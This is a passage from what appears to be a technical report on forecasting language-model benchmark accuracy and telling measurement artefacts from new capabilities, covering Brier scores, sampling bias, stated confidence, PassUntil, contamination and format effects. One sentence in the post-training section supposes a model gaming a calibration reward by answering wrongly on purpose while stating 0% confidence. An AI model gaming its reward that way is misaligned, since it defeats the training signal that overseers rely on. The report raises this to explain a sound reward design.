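D is the number of finetuning examples, B is the level before the rise, and A is the slope afterwards. The other letters are constants. To predict the threshold without finetuning, the team sets D to the number of worked examples normally included in the model's prompt.

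Snell and colleagues tested this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement), using checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA models. They predicted all four thresholds to within 0.1 in loss, in some cases using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. In the earlier constructed example of a bend in MMLU accuracy, going from a loss of 2.3 to the threshold at 2.2 took about three times the compute. If a forecast is made at a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold, an error of that size would remove most of the advance warning. The method does give a probability distribution over possible thresholds, so an evaluator can see how early or late the rise might come.

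If an MMLU threshold partly reflects learning to match answers to letters, finetuning on a few hundred practice questions may bring it forward by teaching the format. The forecast could then be right about the benchmark but provide little evidence about knowledge of its subjects. MMLU also has no proper training set, so the team finetuned on its test questions and measured accuracy on the smaller validation set.

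The method uses accuracy throughout and ignores the probabilities on wrong options. Snell and colleagues also plotted a continuous score computed from the models' probabilities on MMLU and CommonsenseQA and still saw emergence. This agrees with Du and colleagues' result for MMLU and supports adding information, such as results from finetuned models, instead of only changing the score.

### Which score predicts a larger model best

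The methods differ in what they measure and in how far ahead anyone has tested them. Where the tests allow a comparison, the table gives the largest gap in compute between the data used to make a forecast and the forecast's target.

| Method | Measured before the forecast | Use of the wrong options | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage forecast | Loss on the correct answer | Only through the accuracy curve | 6.7 times the compute |
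| Direct power law | Accuracy | Only whether one of them won | 6.7 times |
| Neural network | Past accuracy and token probabilities on web text | Only whether one of them won | 5 times, within one run |
| Scores from expert solutions | Predictions of the expert's tokens | Wrong tokens, but not the listed options | 18 times, within one run |
| Item response theory | Probability of the correct option | At most their total probability | Rankings of 1-billion-parameter models |
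| Hints | Accuracy at several hint levels | None, as the answers are written | More than 1,000 times |
| Finetuning | Accuracy after extra training | Only whether one of them won | 4 times |

None of these methods forecasts the probability of each wrong option. The studies behind them also don't compare the Brier score, option share, log-odds and plain accuracy side by side as predictors of a held-out larger model's accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues tested the Brier score only on how well it fitted accuracy in models they had already trained. Truong and colleagues found that probabilities predicted better than accuracy on several benchmarks, but they predicted rankings for larger models rather than accuracy, and they did not test the Brier score or log-odds.

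The *DataDecide* experiment by Magnusson and colleagues is closest to the missing comparison, since it tested scores with and without a penalty for probability on wrong options. But it too predicted which text collection would produce the better model. A forecast can rank two collections correctly while being 10 points too low for both, which is good enough for choosing data but not for deciding whether a larger model's accuracy has jumped. Patel and colleagues later showed how different ranking collections is from forecasting accuracy. Their best score for ranking the same collections put more than 85% of pairs in the right order using about 0.001% of the target model's compute. That score only counts how often the expert's token is among the model's top five, with more weight on common tokens, and does not predict how accurate the target model will be.

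To compare the scores directly, researchers could extrapolate each one from the same small models, convert it to accuracy, and measure the error on the same larger models. They could report results separately for small models whose accuracy is still near chance. Krajewski and colleagues have released the losses and benchmark results of all their models, so other researchers may be able to run much of this test without training new models.

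## Models that reason before answering or hide their probabilities

Most experiments with the Brier score use base models, which give every option a probability as soon as they have read the question. Evaluators can rarely get such probabilities from the leading models of 2026. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, several developers don't release log-likelihoods, and many tests ask for a written solution or a long piece of work rather than a choice from a list. Evaluators can instead use the frequencies of sampled answers, the model's stated confidence or its success rate over many attempts, but none of these behaves exactly like the probabilities a base model gives the options.

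### Why one chain of reasoning is not enough

A reasoning model's chain of reasoning differs from one attempt to the next, because the software picks each token at random according to its probability. The probability of an option is therefore an average over all the reasoning the model might produce:

P(option | question) = Σ over possible reasoning P(reasoning | question) × P(option | question, reasoning)

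An evaluator cannot add up all the possible reasoning texts. They could read the option probabilities at the end of a single chain, but by then the model has usually settled on an answer. Suppose the reasoning leads to the correct option 60% of the time and to one particular wrong option 40% of the time, and the model then gives almost all the probability to the option it reached. Averaged over many attempts, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and the Brier score is 0.32. If each attempt is scored separately, the score is about 0 in 60% of cases and about 2 in the rest, for an average of 0.80. This average is twice the error rate, so it contains no more information than accuracy.

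### Which developers release log-likelihoods

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off, and reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. It can be in the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, but the probabilities then describe the model without its reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* gives the same condition for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the original GPT-5 returns an error if log-probabilities are requested.

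Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini models on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). These log-probabilities covered only the chosen token and its top alternatives, so an unlikely option could be missing. A developer, J_Kvt, later found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). A reply on Google's forum said this was intended for all 3.X models.

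Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that this interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty. Evaluators can run open-weight models themselves and read every probability, but they have to average over the reasoning for those models too.

### Sampled answers as option shares

The usual substitute is to ask the same question n times and use the fraction of replies that choose each option as its share. These fractions are correct on average, but they vary by chance, and squaring turns the variation into a bias. Let pⱼ be the model's true chance of choosing option j, fⱼ the fraction of the n replies that choose it, and tⱼ the truth (1 or 0). If the replies are independent, the variance of fⱼ is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ÷ n, so

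average of (fⱼ − tⱼ)² = (pⱼ − tⱼ)² + pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ÷ n

Adding this up over the options gives

average sampled Brier score = true Brier score + (1 − Σ pⱼ²) ÷ n

For a model that guesses evenly among four options, Σ pⱼ² is 0.25. With ten samples, the bias is 0.75 ÷ 10 = 0.075, so the model's Brier score averages 0.825 instead of 0.75. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated their Brier scores from log-likelihoods, which avoids this bias.

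| Chance of each option, correct one first | True Brier score | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.750 | 1.500 | 0.825 | 0.758 |
| 0.60 / 0.40 / 0 / 0 | 0.320 | 0.800 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| 0.97 / 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.060 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

If an evaluator sampled one guessing model 10 times per question and another 100 times, the second would appear better by almost 0.07, even though both were only guessing. Using the same n for both models doesn't fully solve the problem, because the bias shrinks as a model's answers become more consistent.

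Subtracting (1 − Σ fⱼ²) ÷ (n − 1) from each question's score removes the bias. The corrected Brier score is the average over all pairs of replies, where a pair counts 0 if at least one reply is right, 1 if the two give different wrong answers, and 2 if both give the same wrong answer. It still penalizes a model more for repeating one wrong answer than for spreading its mistakes over several.

No correction can recover detail missing from a small sample. If the model chooses the correct option 1% of the time, ten replies will miss it in 90% of cases. Log loss is then infinite, and so are the log-odds against the leading wrong option. Even a share near 0.5 has a typical error of 0.16 with ten replies. Averages over a benchmark are much more precise. On 1,000 questions with ten replies each, an average correct share of 1% would still produce about 100 correct replies. Ten replies per question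 are therefore enough to track a benchmark's average, but tracking each wrong option on each question takes many more.

Evaluators also have to accept the provider's sampling settings. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most probable tokens, and top_p removes the least probable ones. Through its compatible interface, Anthropic effectively fixes temperature at 1 and top_p at 0.99 for Claude 4.7 and later models, and returns one answer per request. OpenAI tells developers to leave both settings out when reasoning is on. In DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, setting them has no effect. The shares therefore describe a model under its provider's settings, which may differ from those of other providers. A top_p of 0.99 can also prevent a very unlikely answer from appearing, however many replies the evaluator collects.

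Models will sometimes refuse the question or name no valid option. Dropping those replies has the same effect as dividing each listed option's probability by the total for all listed options, so evaluators should report how many there were.

### Stated confidence

A cheaper substitute is to have the model write down how confident it is, for example "80%", along with its answer. This takes a single reply and no access to probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) scores such numbers with a right-or-wrong Brier score:

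(1/N) × Σ over questions (stated confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It also distinguishes confidence stated before the reasoning from confidence stated after it. Only the second can take into account what the model worked out along the way.

A stated confidence covers only the chosen answer. If a model chooses B with 80% confidence, that doesn't show how the other 20% is divided among A, C and D, so an evaluator can't tell which wrong option came closest to being chosen or, when B is wrong, how much probability the correct answer received. The evaluator could ask for a number for every option, but those numbers may not match how often the model would actually choose each one.

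The right-or-wrong score can also get worse as a model gets better. A model that always states its true accuracy, a, as its confidence has an average Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.09 at 10% accuracy, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.09 again at 90%. If a family of such models improved from 10% to 50% accuracy, its score would nearly triple, and an evaluator who read the score as a measure of ability would conclude that the models were getting worse.

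The confidence a model states is often far from its actual chance of being right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares results on two sets of math problems after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The chance of solving a problem in one attempt was 39.1% lower on the harder set, MinervaMath, than on Math500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. On programming problems, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidences clustered on the same few values for right and wrong answers, even in models trained to be calibrated.

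For this reason *CALIBER* also reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated overall, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

### Calibration after post-training

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. For math and code, developers commonly reward the model only for a correct final answer, so a confident mistake gets the same reward as a hesitant one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* describes models trained this way as systematically overconfident.

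Developers can put calibration into the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) sets out a version that subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence from the reward for a correct answer:

reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

If the model has a chance p of being right, its best choice is to state p, which earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. The reward therefore encourages both honest confidence and better answers. The Brier term alone would not encourage better answers, because a model could earn a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of 0%.

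Training of this kind can transform the Brier score while hardly changing what the model gets right. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gives results before and after calibration training:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Brier score, right-or-wrong | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.383 | 0.049 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers with similar confidence. A model with 34.5% accuracy that stated 34.5% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.226. Lowering the original confidence to that level would therefore have produced about four-fifths of the improvement. The rest requires telling right answers from wrong ones, and according to the paper, the pretrained model already contained the signal for doing so.

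Other training methods improve accuracy and calibration together, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports of its own method.

These measurements cover only stated confidence, so they don't show how post-training changes how often each answer appears among a model's samples. But evaluators who compare models with different post-training should at least report accuracy and calibration error along with any Brier score.

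### Sampling until the model succeeds

Many frontier tests require a model to produce an answer, such as a program that passes a set of checks or a proof of a theorem, instead of choosing from options. A weak model scores zero on them whether it would succeed once in a hundred attempts or never. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a method called PassUntil to measure these low success rates. It samples answers to a question until r of them pass, then estimates the success rate as r ÷ K, where K is the number of attempts. The team set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts if the model had not succeeded.

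This method can detect a success rate of 1 in 50,000, but its estimates can be too high. With r = 1, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time gets an average estimate of about 0.7%, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. At a true rate of 10%, the average estimate is about 26%. The overestimate is proportionally larger for weaker models, so it can make progress with scale look slower than it is. Waiting for two successes and using 1 ÷ (K − 1) avoids the bias, except on questions that reach the limit.

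Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with other text. They expected the negative logarithm of the success rate to follow a power law in the number of parameters, the form that Krajewski and colleagues later used for accuracy and compute. Hu and colleagues fitted the law to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of the largest, both for the average over the whole test and for each question. For questions that the small models never solved, they estimated the success rate from the loss on a correct solution.

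| Test | Actual | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first row, where the forecast by question was off by only 0.05% of the true value. On Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from emojis, it was off by 19%. The Emoji Movie result is still encouraging, because researchers often cite the task as an emergent ability, and both forecasts came from models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test. However, the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the forecasts covered only a small increase in model size.

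PassUntil works only on tasks where a guess almost never succeeds. Random guessing passes a four-option question after four attempts on average, and these lucky passes would hide any small improvement. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It". The method is also too expensive for most tasks that take a model hours. At $1 per attempt, 100,000 attempts at a single question would cost $100,000.

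### Jumps that better measurement does not remove

Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, success rates rose smoothly but faster than the law predicts, and the rate of improvement increased as the models grew. They call this "accelerated emergence". On the other three, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

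Accuracy can rise sharply when a task requires every step to be right, but the team proved that this requirement cannot explain the acceleration. If every step follows the law, the easy steps improve quickly at first, but the hardest step eventually limits performance on the whole task, so growth slows relative to the law. They suggest that a model may contain more than one internal mechanism for solving a task. In the constructed example below, the model uses whichever of two mechanisms works better.

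| Relative size | Success rate, first mechanism | Success rate, second mechanism | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | Almost 0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 0.005% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

Each mechanism follows the law exactly. A forecaster who had only the first two rows would predict 1.7% for the largest model, about a fifth of the true figure. More samples from the small models would not help, because a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

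The evidence for this explanation is thin. Each task had only 20 questions, and the team fitted the two-mechanism curve to results it already had instead of predicting new ones. The team calls its own test of the hypothesis superficial. Still, the acceleration appeared in a measure with very fine resolution, so coarse scoring is unlikely to have caused it.

### Success over several attempts

More recent work extends the forecasts to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Krajewski and colleagues model it as

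log(−log(pass@k)) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C × log k

where C is training compute and the other letters are constants. The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts depend on compute, and on this scale it grew as compute increased. They fitted the formula to HumanEval results with up to 32 attempts and less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute. On results with more attempts or more compute, the average error was 2.8 percentage points.

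Pass@k can also distinguish between models that have the same success rate on a single attempt. Suppose two models each solve 10% of a test on the first attempt. If the first has a 10% chance on every question, its pass@10 is 65%. If the second always solves the same tenth of the questions and never solves the others, its pass@10 stays at 10%. An evaluator looking for early warning should watch the first model more closely, because it has some chance of solving every question.

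### What is lost without a list of wrong answers

On an open-ended task, every failed attempt counts the same, so the Brier score covers only two outcomes, success and failure, and depends entirely on the success rate for each question. The log-odds of the right answer against the strongest wrong option are undefined, because there is no fixed set of wrong answers.

PassUntil and pass@k can't distinguish between two models that each solve a physics problem 1% of the time, even if their wrong answers are very different. One model might give the same wrong answer in 90% of its attempts because it forgets to convert minutes to seconds, while the other produces hundreds of unrelated answers. The first may need only one correction to solve the problem, and possibly many others like it.

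For short answers such as numbers, an evaluator can rebuild part of the list by counting the most common wrong replies. But comparing models requires a fixed list, and a larger model may make mistakes that no smaller model made. Programs and long pieces of work are harder to group, since two failed programs may share a mistake without sharing a line of code. Evaluators can record which checks a program failed or at which step an attempt went wrong. They can also measure how much help a model needs by giving it partial solutions as hints, as van Adrichem and colleagues did. These records show how far an attempt got, but not how close the model came to choosing the right answer over a particular wrong one.

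## How to decide whether a remaining jump is a new capability

When a larger model beats its forecast by a wide margin, an evaluator has to choose between three verdicts:

- An artefact of measurement: the model's ability grew no faster than expected, and the jump comes from chance, the scoring rule, a bad forecast or leaked answers.
- A real change in how the model handles the test: it has learned to answer by letter, for example, and now shows knowledge that smaller models already had.
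- A new capability: the model can do something that the smaller models could not do in any format, and their results gave no reason to expect it.

The difference between the last two matters for safety. If a model has only learned to answer multiple-choice questions by letter, smaller models may already have been giving the same knowledge to anyone who asked in plain words, and the risk may have existed before the jump.

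Researchers have no agreed procedure for this decision, so the nine checks below are this report's own synthesis of the experiments. They start with measurement errors, because a jump caused by one needs no further explanation.

One hypothetical example illustrates all of them. Two developers each train a family of base models and test them on the same 1,000 four-option science questions, which the models answer by letter. In both families, the three small models score 25%, 26% and 28%, and the forecast for the next model is 30%, with a 90% interval from 25% to 35%. The larger models, X in one family and Y in the other, both score 45%.

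### What researchers mean by "emergent"

Whether a jump counts as emergent depends on the definition as well as the evidence. Wei and colleagues required a rise to be both sharp and unpredictable, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo mainly disputed the sharpness. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, focus more on unpredictability. They made MMLU accuracy predictable from much smaller models without changing the metric, and argue that this removes most of what makes emergence ominous.

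Other researchers look for a change inside the model. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. He calls an ability emergent if it arises from many simple parts acting together and none of them has it alone, as with recognizing cats in pictures. This definition is too broad to distinguish a jump from a gradual gain.

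*The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) offers a more specific theory, that a network moves from one internal algorithm to another during training, and that a larger network can form algorithms that a smaller one cannot. In this theory, emergence happens when a network reaches a better algorithm. The theory starts from a conjecture that a network's parameters can be translated into such algorithms, and Gokhale says it is currently prohibitively difficult to use the parameters to calculate how a network moves between algorithms.

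The strictest requirement comes from *Position* (2023), a paper by Rogers and Luccioni on common claims about language models. They would call a property emergent only if the training data contained no evidence on which the model could have based its outputs.

Learning to answer multiple-choice questions by letter is a good test of these definitions. It can happen within a short stretch of training, and it seems to involve a new internal mechanism. But practice questions make it predictable, and the web has many exams that models can learn it from.

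### Check 1: sampling error and the forecast

If the true accuracy were 30%, the random error on 1,000 questions would be about 1.4 percentage points. The observed score is 15 points above the forecast, more than ten times that error, so luck with the questions cannot explain the gap.

The forecast also has an error, usually larger than the sampling error. A 90% interval of 5 points on either side corresponds to a typical error of about 3 points. If that interval doesn't already include the sampling error of 1.4 points, the combined error is √(3² + 1.4²), or about 3.3 points, and the gap is still more than four times as large.

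This calculation is reliable only if the interval is accurate. Curves fitted to models near chance can miss by far more than 5 points, and van Adrichem and colleagues found a median error of 21 points for ordinary forecasts. The evaluator should therefore check the interval by leaving out the largest of the small models, forecasting its score from the others, and repeating this on other tests. If these forecasts often miss by 10 or 15 points, the interval is too narrow and there may be no jump to explain.

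A developer who makes a separate forecast for each of MMLU's 57 subjects should expect about six results to fall outside their 90% intervals, even if every forecast is sound. So anyone who picks out the biggest surprise afterwards needs to compare it with an interval wider than 90%.

The evaluation must also use the same prompt, software and length correction for every model. In the constructed case it did, and the results for earlier models had fallen within the method's forecast intervals.

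### Check 2: repeated training runs

A jump can depend on the random seed, as Zhao and colleagues showed with small models. Training small models with extra seeds takes much less compute than repeating a large run and is often more informative. Suppose 30% of runs at each of three small sizes would acquire the ability. With one run per size, there is a 34% chance that none of them acquires it, compared with 3% for ten runs at a single size.

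Seeds do not always matter this much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, cites a comparison of training runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages regardless of seed, although some runs differed substantially.

If a second large run fails to reproduce the jump, the original model still has the ability, but the developer can't attribute it to scale. In the constructed case, ten more runs at each small size all score between 23% and 30%, and a second large run scores 44% for X and 46% for Y.

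### Check 3: log-odds and the Brier score

Accuracy can miss progress that shows up in the share of probability each option receives. Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 questions, the largest of the small models answers 280 correctly, and on another 170 the correct option trails the strongest wrong one by less than 0.1 in log-odds. If the log-odds have been rising by 0.1 with each increase in size, the next model should answer 450 correctly. Anyone who had looked at the log-odds would then have expected a score of 45%, and the jump would look like a new capability only because progress was measured by accuracy.

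Neither family in the constructed case fits this pattern. The small models' log-odds show no trend, and their Brier scores are about 0.76, no better than the guessing baseline of 0.75. X and Y both score 0.70, so their probabilities carry information about the right answers that better calibration alone could not supply.

A jump that remains after this check can still come from the question format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted Brier scores for MMLU and still saw a sharp improvement between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP of training compute. They found the same on ARC and HellaSwag when they presented the questions with answer letters. A model that learns to match answers to letters gives the correct letter more probability, so every score based on letter probabilities will improve, whether or not the model has learned any science.

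### Check 4: which questions moved

The evaluator next compares the larger model with the largest small one, question by question. Newly solved questions prove little by themselves, because if two models guessed independently on 1,000 four-choice questions, the second would get about 188 right that the first got wrong, and about as many wrong that the first got right. The evaluator should instead look at the net gain in groups of questions that share a subject, a type of wording or a correct letter. These groups should be chosen in advance or confirmed on held-back questions, because sorting questions by the models' own scores can create false trends.

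In the constructed case, each letter is correct on 250 questions, and another 250 questions require a two-step calculation.

| Family | Questions | Largest small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Correct answer is A (250) | 94% | 48% |
| X | Correct answer is B, C or D (750) | 6% | 44% |
| Y | Two-step calculations (250) | 26% | 92% |
| Y | All others (750) | 29% | 29% |

The small X model answered A nearly every time. The larger one does worse on questions where A is right and much better on the rest, which new knowledge of science would not explain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mention that small models have a particularly strong preference for A. In family Y, almost all of the gain comes from the calculations.

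Groups chosen by hand can miss the pattern that matters. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed POLCA, a method that finds groups automatically by breaking down the changes in each example's loss during training and putting examples with similar changes together. On synthetic arithmetic and English text, it found groups that the model had learned abruptly, although the overall loss curve showed no abrupt change.

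An average can therefore hide real jumps as well as create false ones. Barez and colleagues describe one theory in which a model learns many separate skills abruptly, but at different times because the skills occur at different frequencies in the data, so the total loss falls smoothly.

### Check 5: letters against full text

If a jump appears only when the model answers by letter, the model has probably learned something about letters. The best evidence on this comes from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because around then developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and question-answer material to pretraining data. They then fitted the equation

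accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

C is training compute, and c is the logarithm of the compute at which accuracy begins to rise above chance. "New" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute.

| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage, full text | Newer models' advantage, letters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Small, not significant | More than 7 points |
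| ARC, Challenge set | Small, not significant | Large, about as on MMLU |
| HellaSwag | Small, not significant | Large, about as on MMLU |

Both columns use the same questions, so if the newer models knew more of the answers, they should have had an advantage in full text too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models are mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions.

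#### A test that needs no knowledge

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measured that skill directly. Each prompt contains a fact, such as that corn is yellow, followed by a question about the color of corn and four lettered colors to choose from. Every model in the study could write the right color without the list, so any mistakes with the list came from the format.

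The team tested checkpoints of OLMo 7B on this task. Accuracy rose from near guessing to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while some of the same checkpoints still did poorly on harder benchmarks. When the model first became accurate, it ranked the letters correctly but by small margins, which became wide only after much more training. A Brier score would therefore keep improving on this task long after accuracy had levelled off.

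The design also controls for a model's preference for one letter. The researchers put the correct answer in each of the four positions and averaged the results, so a model that always answers A scores 25%. When they compared models, they also replaced the usual letters with Q, Z, R and X or with numbers, and reported each model's worst result.

In the constructed case, the small X model scores 31% on the color task and the larger one scores 99%. Both Y models score at least 98%.

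#### Why full text is not a perfect measure of knowledge

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked the same facts in several formats during training. The table gives the step at which the facts became usable in each format.

| Format | Training step |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence or filling in a blank | 70,000 |
| Open question | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 |
| Multiple choice with a negated question | 868,000 |

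An evaluator using only negated questions would have placed the model's competence about twelve times as late in training as one using sentence completion. This makes it more plausible that a single word such as "not" can delay a model's success on a whole group of questions.

The study also found that after a fact had first appeared in some other format, it showed up in multiple choice by the expected step 72.3% of the time, but in sentence completion only 31.9% of the time. A model may be able to pick a fact out of a list but fail to complete a sentence with it. So failure to produce a fact in full text is weaker evidence that the model lacks it than success is that the model has it.

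From the smallest model to the largest, Family X scores 34%, 38%, 42% and 46% in full text, so its jump disappears. Family Y scores 27%, 27%, 29% and 44%. Its jump remains, which rules out letters as the explanation.

### Check 6: contamination and practice

A model may have seen the test questions during training. In the constructed case, an underlying accuracy of 30% would rise to 45% if the model had memorized the answers to about 214 of the 1,000 questions. Larger models may memorize more than smaller ones trained on the same text, so leaked answers could be mistaken for an effect of scale.

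A developer can search the training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, which looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and paraphrased tasks. Checking those pairs, about 5 million in all, is manageable, but a pretraining collection contains trillions of tokens. Barez and colleagues describe OLMoTrace, a tool that can search a collection of that size, though only for exact matches.

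Practice is harder to detect because it doesn't have to include any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call it "training on the test task" and regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. They gave all 56 models the same additional practice before testing them, rather than trying to find out how much each had already received. The additional practice consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 math examples for GSM8K.

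Before the practice, newer models led older ones trained with equal compute by more than 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. Afterwards, neither difference was statistically significant. The older models had gained far more, and some that had scored at chance made double-digit improvements.

To produce the gap deliberately, the team then gave copies of older models one round of practice and compared them with the originals. The copies' lead was slightly larger than that of the newer models, and it disappeared when both groups received further practice. In appendices, the team reports similar findings for 36 instruction and chat models and for five more benchmarks, including the graduate-level science test GPQA.

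Working through 600,000 math examples could well teach a model mathematics as well as the test format, so equal practice may remove a real difference in ability on GSM8K along with a superficial one. It is safer to conclude that practice removed only a superficial difference on MMLU, because the newer models had no significant advantage in the full-text results even without extra practice.

In the constructed case, neither developer finds test questions in the training data. But X's developer finds that the larger model's data included exam-style questions that were missing from the small models' data. The forecast assumed the same training recipe at every size, so it was not a fair prediction for X.

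### Whether format explains the MMLU threshold

Performance on MMLU stayed flat until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of the task, but several findings suggest that the answer format was a major cause.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the older models increasing amounts of practice and measured the compute at which MMLU accuracy rose above chance. Without practice, this took about 10²² FLOP, the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 64,000 practice questions, it took about 17 times less, or 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before practice and 95% after it. Full-text scoring also made the rise smoother, even without practice.

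Wei and colleagues' 2022 results support the same conclusion. In an appendix, they divided MMLU's subjects into humanities, social science, STEM and other. The Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 7 billion parameters scored near chance in all four categories, the largest models scored above chance, and the four plots had similar shapes. A model that had just learned to use answer letters would improve in every subject at once.

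This evidence is not conclusive, because wider general knowledge would also raise scores in all four areas together, and 64,000 practice questions may teach some facts as well as the format. The OLMo checkpoints that had mastered the color task still did poorly on harder benchmarks, so being able to answer with letters is not enough to do well on MMLU. Du and colleagues also found a threshold at about the same loss on grade-school math problems, which require written answers instead of letters.

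Learning the format most likely explains much of why MMLU accuracy stays at chance for so long and then rises. How far it rises depends on what the model knows, and the math threshold needs a different explanation. Scoring Du and colleagues' checkpoints on the full text of the answers and on the color task would test the format explanation directly. If the full-text score rose steadily while the color task jumped at a loss of 2.2, the MMLU threshold would belong under the second verdict, a change in how the model handles the test.

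### Check 7: fresh and open-ended questions

The most convincing test for memorized answers uses questions written after the developer collected the training data. With 300 such questions, the standard error at 45% accuracy is about 2.9 points, small enough to tell 45% from 30%. The questions should also differ in substance from older ones. *Position* warns that supposedly new tests can closely resemble something in the training data, and cites a finding that about 30% of test items in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the training data.

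Asking for a written answer also removes the list of options, which rules out both letter-matching and elimination of implausible options. Because this makes the test harder, the evaluator should compare the result with a forecast from the small models' written answers, not with the multiple-choice score.

X scores 44% on fresh multiple-choice questions and Y scores 46%, so memorization is not the cause in either family. When X's models write out their answers, the three small ones get 12%, 15% and 18% right and the larger one gets 21%, which continues the trend. When Y's models write out answers to the calculation questions, the largest of the small models gets 3% right and the larger model gets 74%.

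Y's developer also tests the two steps of each calculation separately, because gradual gains on single steps can make correct complete answers appear suddenly. The small models do poorly on both steps and don't improve with size, which rules out gradual gains as the explanation for the jump.

### Check 8: help for the smaller models

If a small model reaches the larger model's score after better prompting or a little finetuning, it already had the ability. The finetuning questions should come from unrelated subjects, so that they teach the format without the answers. They do not have to resemble the test closely. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment, finetuning on the general multiple-choice collection also removed the newer models' advantage on ARC and HellaSwag.

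Both developers in the constructed case give all their models 5,000 practice questions about history and law, then repeat the forecast.

| Family | Small models after practice | New forecast | Larger model after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 35%, 39%, 43% | 47% | 47% |
| Y | 29%, 30%, 31% | 32% | 46% |

The jump has disappeared in family X but remains in family Y. Y's developer also gives the small models worked examples of two-step calculations, but these hardly help.

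No rule determines how much practice is fair to give a small model. Ten worked examples mostly reveal what a model can already do, while hundreds of thousands can teach it something new. The evaluator should therefore report scores at several amounts of practice, and Snell and colleagues extrapolate from this kind of series. If the small model needs only a few hundred examples, it probably had most of the ability already. The larger model's success without practice is still worth calling new if the small model needs as many examples as a person would use to teach the subject from the beginning.

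### Check 9: measurements inside the model

Internal measurements come last because they take the most work and are the hardest to interpret. They are most useful for testing a specific suspicion from an earlier check, for example that the small X model picks the right option but fails to give its letter.

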